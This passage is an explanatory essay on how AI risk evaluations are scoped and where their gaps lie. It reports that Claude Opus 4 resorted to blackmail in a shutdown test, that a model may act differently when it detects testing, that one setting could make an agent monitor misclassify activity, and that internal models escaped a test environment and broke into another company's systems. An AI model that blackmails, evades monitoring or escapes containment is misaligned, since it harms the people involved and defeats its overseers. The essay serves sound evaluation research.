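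| At least 20 business days | Designing, correcting and repeating tests | Whether the model will change before release |

External evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models that Anthropic released in 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The European code of practice calls for at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 before the code was final, so the comparison is fairer for Sonnet 4.5.

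Charnock and colleagues base their case on earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not measure how many dangers an evaluator misses in a week. Their general conclusion is still hard to dispute. They acknowledge that deeper access makes leaks more likely and that long evaluations take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. They think secure systems, legal agreements and work on the developer's premises can probably keep these problems manageable.

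Testing a model by sending it prompts can miss rare dangerous answers. Suppose an evaluator sends 600 prompts in a week and never gets a dangerous answer. By the rule for rare harms (3 ÷ *n*), the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 200. If misusers then sent 10,000 similar prompts, they could get as many as 50 dangerous answers, or more if they are better than the evaluator at writing such prompts.

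The access an evaluator needs also depends on the pathway. To judge the danger from public use, evaluators need at least as much access as the public will have, and preferably more, so that if they fail to get dangerous help, that is good evidence that users will fail too. To judge the danger from stolen weights, they need to be able to train the model further, because a thief could do the same.

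The information evaluators receive can be similarly limited. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI confirming to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That confirmation is useful if the internal tests were good, but METR could not tell from it whether they were. METR received more information for its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). It also used its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete, which it had not made specifically for the review.

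Evaluators who write the questions can still lack control of the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Among the twelve projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, data, funding or model access used for it were at best partly independent. The sample is small and based on published documents, but the distinction between designing a test and controlling it is useful because an evaluator in Kenya's position might not be able to repeat a test whose result looked wrong.

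### Questions that already exist

When time is short, evaluators tend to use tools that are already available. Charnock and colleagues list public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, among the tools that evaluators rely on in short evaluations. Limits on access can therefore lead evaluators to test what is convenient.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well widely used benchmarks cover the risks in European AI rules. They collected 194,955 questions and, after checking a language model's judgements, used it to match each question to the EU's list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself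 or develop AI on its own.

These percentages come from a revised version of the study. In the first version, made-up answers accounted for 53.7% of the collection and discriminatory bias came second at 28.9%. The two versions calculated the shares differently, but such a large change suggests the exact figures depend a good deal on how the researchers set up the sorting. The zeros appeared in both versions and are more reliable.

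The study covers only public benchmarks. Developers also run private tests, and some of those may cover loss of control. Many of the public benchmarks were designed to compare models' general abilities, which is a legitimate purpose. But a company that relied on them to show it had covered the European risks would have no evidence about some of the worst ones.

Convenience also affects how evaluators ask questions. A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, while a specialist may have to read an open-ended one. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a November 2026 post in which Anthropic warned that results can change with the format of the question and even the arrangement of the answer options. Anthropic also warned against tests that stop after a single prompt, because people often extract harmful information gradually, and a model that responds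 safely to the first message may no longer do so by the fifth.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Written questions are a convenient substitute for measuring whether a model helps people do laboratory work, which is harder. Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of tasks, such as growing cells, that together resembled a demanding virology project.

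Models of that period already did well on written biology tests, but they made no significant difference in the laboratory. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but it is compatible with no effect, a slight hindrance or a worthwhile benefit.

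A model can do well on a written test and still be of little help to a novice. The test describes the problem clearly, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately before the model can help. Good advice also doesn't give the novice manual skill. And because a project has many steps that must all succeed, most novices may still fail even if the model improves their chances at each one.

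Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of success at each. If a model raises that to 55%, the chance of completing the project changes from

0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1%

to

0.55⁵ ≈ 5.0%

The model has made success about 1.6 times as likely, but in a trial with 76 people per group, the expected number of successes would be about 2.4 without the model and 3.8 with it. A trial of that size would almost certainly fail to detect the difference. The same improvement could matter a great deal if thousands of people attempted the project.

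The result is also more than a year old, and models have improved quickly since then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials," in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He gave no figures and was defending the company's record, but he was also explaining why Anthropic keeps safeguards strict enough to annoy biologists and cost it business, which makes the statement somewhat more credible. The 2025 trial therefore gives little reassurance about the models of late 2026. It also tested only novices, and trained biologists could benefit more because they already have the practical skills.

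### Whether a test gives a lower bound

People who test AI models often describe their results as a lower bound on danger, reasoning that a model's true ability should be at least as great as its measured ability. A model that breaks into a practice network during a test can clearly do so, but if it fails, someone with better prompts, better tools or more time might still get it to succeed.

This is mostly right as a claim about ability, provided the model solved the task itself and did not remember a published answer or benefit from a marking error. Luck matters too, because a model that succeeds 7 times out of 10 may have a true success rate of 50%. But testers who have little time or can only send prompts are more likely to underestimate a model than overestimate it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo raised this possibility about Claude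 Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception in the tests might not have reflected how it would behave elsewhere.

The claim is less reliable when testers measure what a model tends to do. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave several models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the researchers had deliberately blocked its gentler options, for instance by stating that the chief executive was on a plane and out of reach. The experiment showed that a model could resort to blackmail in some situation, but it gave almost no information about how often an office assistant would do so in ordinary use, where the rate could be far lower than in the test.

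The UK's AI Security Institute had criticized such tests more broadly that July. It wrote that many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and that people often overinterpreted the results. The researchers replied that extreme scenarios help to identify real dangers, which is fair as long as nobody treats the results as an estimate of how often those dangers occur.

The claim can also fail when someone moves from ability to harm. For misuse, the chance of harm is roughly:

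chance that someone tries × chance that they get the model's help × chance that they then succeed

A written test covers only part of the last term. It leaves out the equipment, materials and practical skill an attacker needs, and the chance that police or colleagues will notice. A high score can therefore overstate the danger to the public, even if the model knows more than the test revealed.

Safeguards affect the middle term. Evaluators normally run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that protect released models, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes. Suppose a model can complete 60% of harmful tasks in such a test, and the safeguards on the public version stop nine out of ten requests. Someone who asks once would then get working help only 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1). But if that person could rephrase the request ten times, and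 each attempt had an independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The person would then get working help about 39% of the time (0.6 × 0.65), so the safeguard would have reduced the danger much less than it first seemed. If someone had stolen the weights and disabled the safeguards, the full 60% from the test would apply, and further training might raise that figure.

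## Which scoping practices carry over to AI evaluation

Assessors of chemicals and industrial plants use several methods to set an assessment's scope and check it for gaps. AI companies and researchers have tried most of these methods, but usually only once or on a small scale. Some need little change to work for AI models, while others depend on facts about chemicals that aren't true of models.

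### Publishing the scope and its exclusions

In a good record of a polluted site, the assessors state which exposure pathways they left out, why, and on what evidence. An AI developer could likewise list the harms, users, tools and pathways it tested, and give a reason for each plausible one it left out.

Developers have partly explained how they choose which dangers to evaluate. In the SaferAI audit, Stelling and colleagues scored only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% for explaining why they had excluded particular dangers. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a danger but did not explain which criteria the excluded ones had failed. Cohere said it left out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-copying models because research on them was immature and often lacked clear threat models. This is candid, but immature research leaves the size of a danger uncertain rather than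 showing that it is small.

Evaluations can also omit people and places. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that anyone who releases a safety benchmark should state which languages, legal systems and settings it doesn't represent, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the gaps matter.

The strongest objection is that a published list can look more complete than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier warning by Koessler and Schuett that lists of AI risks can mislead in this way. A list can also become a formality. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the safety engineers' term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm a decision already made. A company could write its exclusions this way too. But outsiders can dispute a written reason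 for excluding a danger, which is hard to do if the company never mentions the danger.

### Systematic hazard analysis

AI companies mostly identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. Mylius tried a more systematic method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines each instruction in a system for ways it could be unsafe. The test case was an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can read and change the company's code and use a web browser, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The worry is that it will send the code to outsiders.

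Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, published four of the hazards as examples, and traced one of those to its causes. The causes included a safeguard that fails without anyone checking it, and two in which nothing breaks: commercial pressure that delays a shutdown, and a human reviewer whom the agent persuades to trust its work.

Mylius compared the STPA results with an earlier sketch of a safety case for the same scenario. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Mylius concluded that STPA had identified causes the sketch did not address. This is weak evidence that STPA works better than unstructured methods, because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and no second team spent the same time on the problem without STPA. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

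The study provides even less evidence about missing harms. The 18 hazards came from a threat model that Mylius assumed already existed, so the exercise tested whether STPA could explain known hazards. The six losses also all fall on the company: legal trouble and the loss of intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money or the ability to operate. Harm to the public would therefore count only if it also harmed the company. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as damage to national security.

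A later study, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), applied STPA to an AI tool that helps engineers analyse hazards. It found fairly mundane hazards that are still worth knowing about, such as the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors, or someone steering the analysis by tampering with the system description.

Neither study examined a major developer's live systems. Mylius recommends a pilot in which one or two people spend a few weeks learning the method, apply it to a single threat model, and compare their results and costs with the company's existing analysis. The pilot seems small enough to be worth running.

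A more serious objection than cost is that engineers designed these methods for systems with clear boundaries. Ziosi and colleagues think the complexity and general purpose of AI models can make methods like HAZOP, in which a team works through a plant's drawings, hard to apply. This is less of a problem inside a company, where someone can list the staff, permissions and instructions, than with a public chatbot, where nobody can list everyone who might misuse it.

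*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from the model instead. Assessors go through the model's abilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings let it do, and ask what harm each could lead to. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as factors of ten. The method, which comes with a workbook, should help assessors look beyond the commonly cited dangers, but it still needs a trial to measure how many more they find.

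### Open-ended red teaming

In red teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers often give them a list of harms to look for. In open-ended red teaming, the testers also look for harms that nobody has listed.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that one set of exploratory findings led OpenAI to test whether a model could encrypt or compress text for another model to decode. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the frameworks in the SaferAI audit contain no firm commitment to it.

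Red teams can drift back towards familiar harms. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that they tend to cover harms that are easy to measure, relevant to regulation or already controversial. A list of harms is also a weaker test when the staff who defend the system know it beforehand. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming at work, found that these staff often strengthen the system against the listed harms in particular.

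Gaikwad tested how much a benchmark can miss when it leaves out most of the world's languages. He or she gave an open model 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe. Another AI model graded the answers and no native speaker checked the grades, so some of the 35 may be errors. The test used an existing list of harms, so it is evidence of a neglected population rather than of a new kind of harm.

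Finding nothing is hard to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to give a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 prompts or to 1 in 200. If 520 prompts produce none, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

(0.99 ÷ 0.995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.07

and its probability falls from 50% to about 7%. But if the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is

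(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

and the probability falls only to about 44%. The same clean result is strong evidence about common harms and almost worthless for rare ones.

Better testers can help more than extra prompts. In an illustrative case where a team would find a harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful search lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. Nobody can calculate such figures for a harm that no one has thought of, so open-ended red teaming is useful for adding items to a scope but can't show that the scope is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the risks a team covers depend on who is in it, what instructions they get and which tools the model can use.

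*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that researchers have not agreed on what red teaming should cover or how to judge it, so companies can use it partly for show. A company could respond by publishing the instructions it gave the testers and identifying which of their findings changed its list of dangers.

### Independent teams scoping the same model

To repeat the ammonia plant exercise for AI, a developer would ask two or more teams to list the harms and pathways for one model before they saw the developer's list or each other's. No exercise of this kind seems to have been published. Several organisations have tested the same model, but testing against a developer's questions doesn't show which questions the testers would have chosen themselves.

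Gaikwad describes UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from queries that 155 African experts wrote about their own fields. Its creators found that English-centred benchmarks had overstated how safe models were in other languages. In medicine, similarly, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. A second team with a similar background might well have repeated the mistake.

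*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which describes a public red-teaming exercise, raises the concern that in-house teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name. It adds that large outside exercises are rare.

The main obstacle is keeping assessors independent of the developer. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer defined the scope and chose and paid the assessor. Two teams working under those terms would probably produce similar lists. Pooled funding and a regulator that assigns assessors in rotation would help. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, but drawing up a list takes far less time than testing everything on it, so this is one of the less time-consuming practices to try.

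### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Banking and nuclear regulators already carry out similar inspections. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts at embedded assessment.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was a single setting that could cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making monitoring much less likely. METR thought this would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, which is good evidence that access affects what evaluators can find.

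In July and August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Both visits addressed narrow questions. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments of at least three areas: how internal agents are monitored, how their actions are limited, and whether the models are aligned. Evaluators would publish detailed quarterly reports, from which the developer could remove only sensitive information. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. The proposal focuses on internal use partly because it seems feasible to assess now, though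 Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to range more widely and find "unknown unknowns."

Companies worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets, make embarrassing discoveries or create legal liability. Precedents for reducing leaks include a one-year restriction that stops some senior US bank examiners from taking jobs at banks they supervised. A voluntary scheme creates a harder problem, because only the companies that take part face these risks. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage. Evaluators who stay a long time may also come to share the company's view of which harms matter, so it would be sensible to replace some of them regularly.

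### Reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts and followed the example of medical reporting standards. Under STREAM, a developer explains the threat model behind each test and states which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. The developer also reports the exact version tested, the safeguards in place, the methods used to draw out the model's ability, and any notable disagreement about the results. Outsiders can use the checklist to grade a company's report even if the company hasn't adopted it.

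STREAM covers the quality of the report, and McCaslin and colleagues say that it does not judge the tests themselves. A company could meet every criterion for one easy biology test without ever mentioning cyberattacks. Still, a reader who knows the threat model can tell that a test of novices provides little evidence about trained biologists. Adding a list of the plausible dangers that the developer did not test would make STREAM a partial check on scope.

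### How far the comparison with chemicals holds

Ziosi and colleagues note that a model's abilities depend on prompting and on the tools connected to it. A solvent's toxicity, by contrast, doesn't depend on the instructions written for it. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a physical system obeys fixed laws, whereas a developer can alter a model's behaviour by training it further. Engineers can also work out how often a power grid will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts, but they can't do this for a model.

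Unlike chemicals, people adapt to safeguards. A model's uses are much more open-ended than those listed on a pesticide's label. A developer also has to consider foreseeable misuse, which most organisations do not list systematically.

Surveillance is also a weaker check for AI. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports and may reflect what attracts attention. Gaikwad points out that they also draw mostly on English-language news. AI companies have more detailed records of how people use their products than most chemical manufacturers do, but they publish little of this information.

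These differences are easy to exaggerate. Diclofenac's chemistry was stable, but regulators still missed its pathway to vultures, and US chemicals law also covers reasonably foreseeable uses. But the differences do rule out treating an exclusion as settled for years. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety engineers identify hazards from the start of a system's development until its retirement, whereas AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a system. Passengers can trust an aircraft because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because the test flights didn't crash.

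Written exclusions carry over to AI evaluation if the developer ties them to a model version, a set of tools and a review date. Systematic hazard analysis carries over best to a company's internal systems, and reporting standards need little change. Open-ended searches, independent scoping and embedded assessments matter more for AI than for most chemicals, because evaluators have less past experience with AI.

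### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Safety engineers usually express risk as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues argue that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that make it likely, such as who wants to cause it and what the model can access. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if only one can change a company's code.

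Supporters of capability thresholds argue that nobody has the data to estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack, but testers can at least measure an ability before anyone uses it. This argument justifies including a danger in the scope when a model scores high on the relevant test. A low score is a weaker reason to exclude one, because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability. Some harms, such as discrimination, may not show up in a test of ability.

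### The case for limits

Thorough testing is expensive, and EU law requires regulators to keep burdens proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, after a series of workshops held by the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. An evaluation that regulators require should be suitable (it provides enough information about the risk), necessary (no less burdensome test would be as informative) and balanced (the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit).

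They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. In the cheapest test in their cyber example, evaluators show the model which section of code contains a flaw. If the model can exploit the flaw, evaluators can move on to more realistic and expensive tests. If it can't, it is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided. That inference is sound if the model is trying and has the tools its users will have.

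Testing in tiers can also make a wide scope affordable. Suppose a quick screen takes 2 days for each harm and a full evaluation takes 40. Screening 30 harms and fully evaluating the 4 that look worrying would take

(30 × 2) + (4 × 40) = 220 days

compared with 1,200 days to evaluate all 30 fully. These figures are invented, and some harms have no quick test. But they show that proportionality is mainly an argument for limiting how deeply evaluators test each harm. It gives much less support to leaving a harm off the list, since the cheap test can't reassure anyone about a danger it doesn't cover.

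Publishing a detailed threat model is risky because it could show an attacker which steps to attempt or which uses nobody is monitoring. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers withhold sensitive details from the public, show them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and publish that body's statement. Meta has published threat scenarios in general terms, so some openness is possible. The name of an excluded danger and the general reason for excluding it will seldom be sensitive.

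### A scope statement for an imagined model

Suppose a company plans to sell an assistant that reads and writes text, searches the web and runs code. Customers use it over the internet, and the company keeps the weights. The scope includes fraud, manipulation, help with biological and chemical weapons, and sabotage by the model itself. It covers novices and specialists, as well as public use, theft of the weights and use inside the company. The draft statement contains three proposed exclusions.

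| Excluded | Reason | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training by customers | The company doesn't offer it | Outside testers found no way for a customer's account to change the weights | The company offers further training or releases the weights |
| Imitation of a real person's voice | The model produces only text | The technical specification of the version on sale | The company adds audio |
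| Cyberattacks | The model completed none of 200 test tasks | A test in March without web access or the ability to run code | Nothing stated |

Excluding further training by customers is justified because the pathway lacks a necessary part and somebody has checked that it is missing. The exclusion does not cover a thief who trains a stolen copy, so stolen weights stay in scope.

Excluding voice imitation is also justified. A customer could paste the assistant's text into a separate program that copies voices, but that program can copy them without the assistant. The assistant could still write the script for a fraudulent call, so fraud stays in scope.

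The company's test doesn't justify excluding cyberattacks from the scope. Two hundred failures would be useful evidence about a model with no tools, but customers will get one that can search the web and run code. The company could repeat the test with those tools and a realistic amount of time. If it can't do so before the release, it should keep cyberattacks in the scope and report that it hasn't assessed them.
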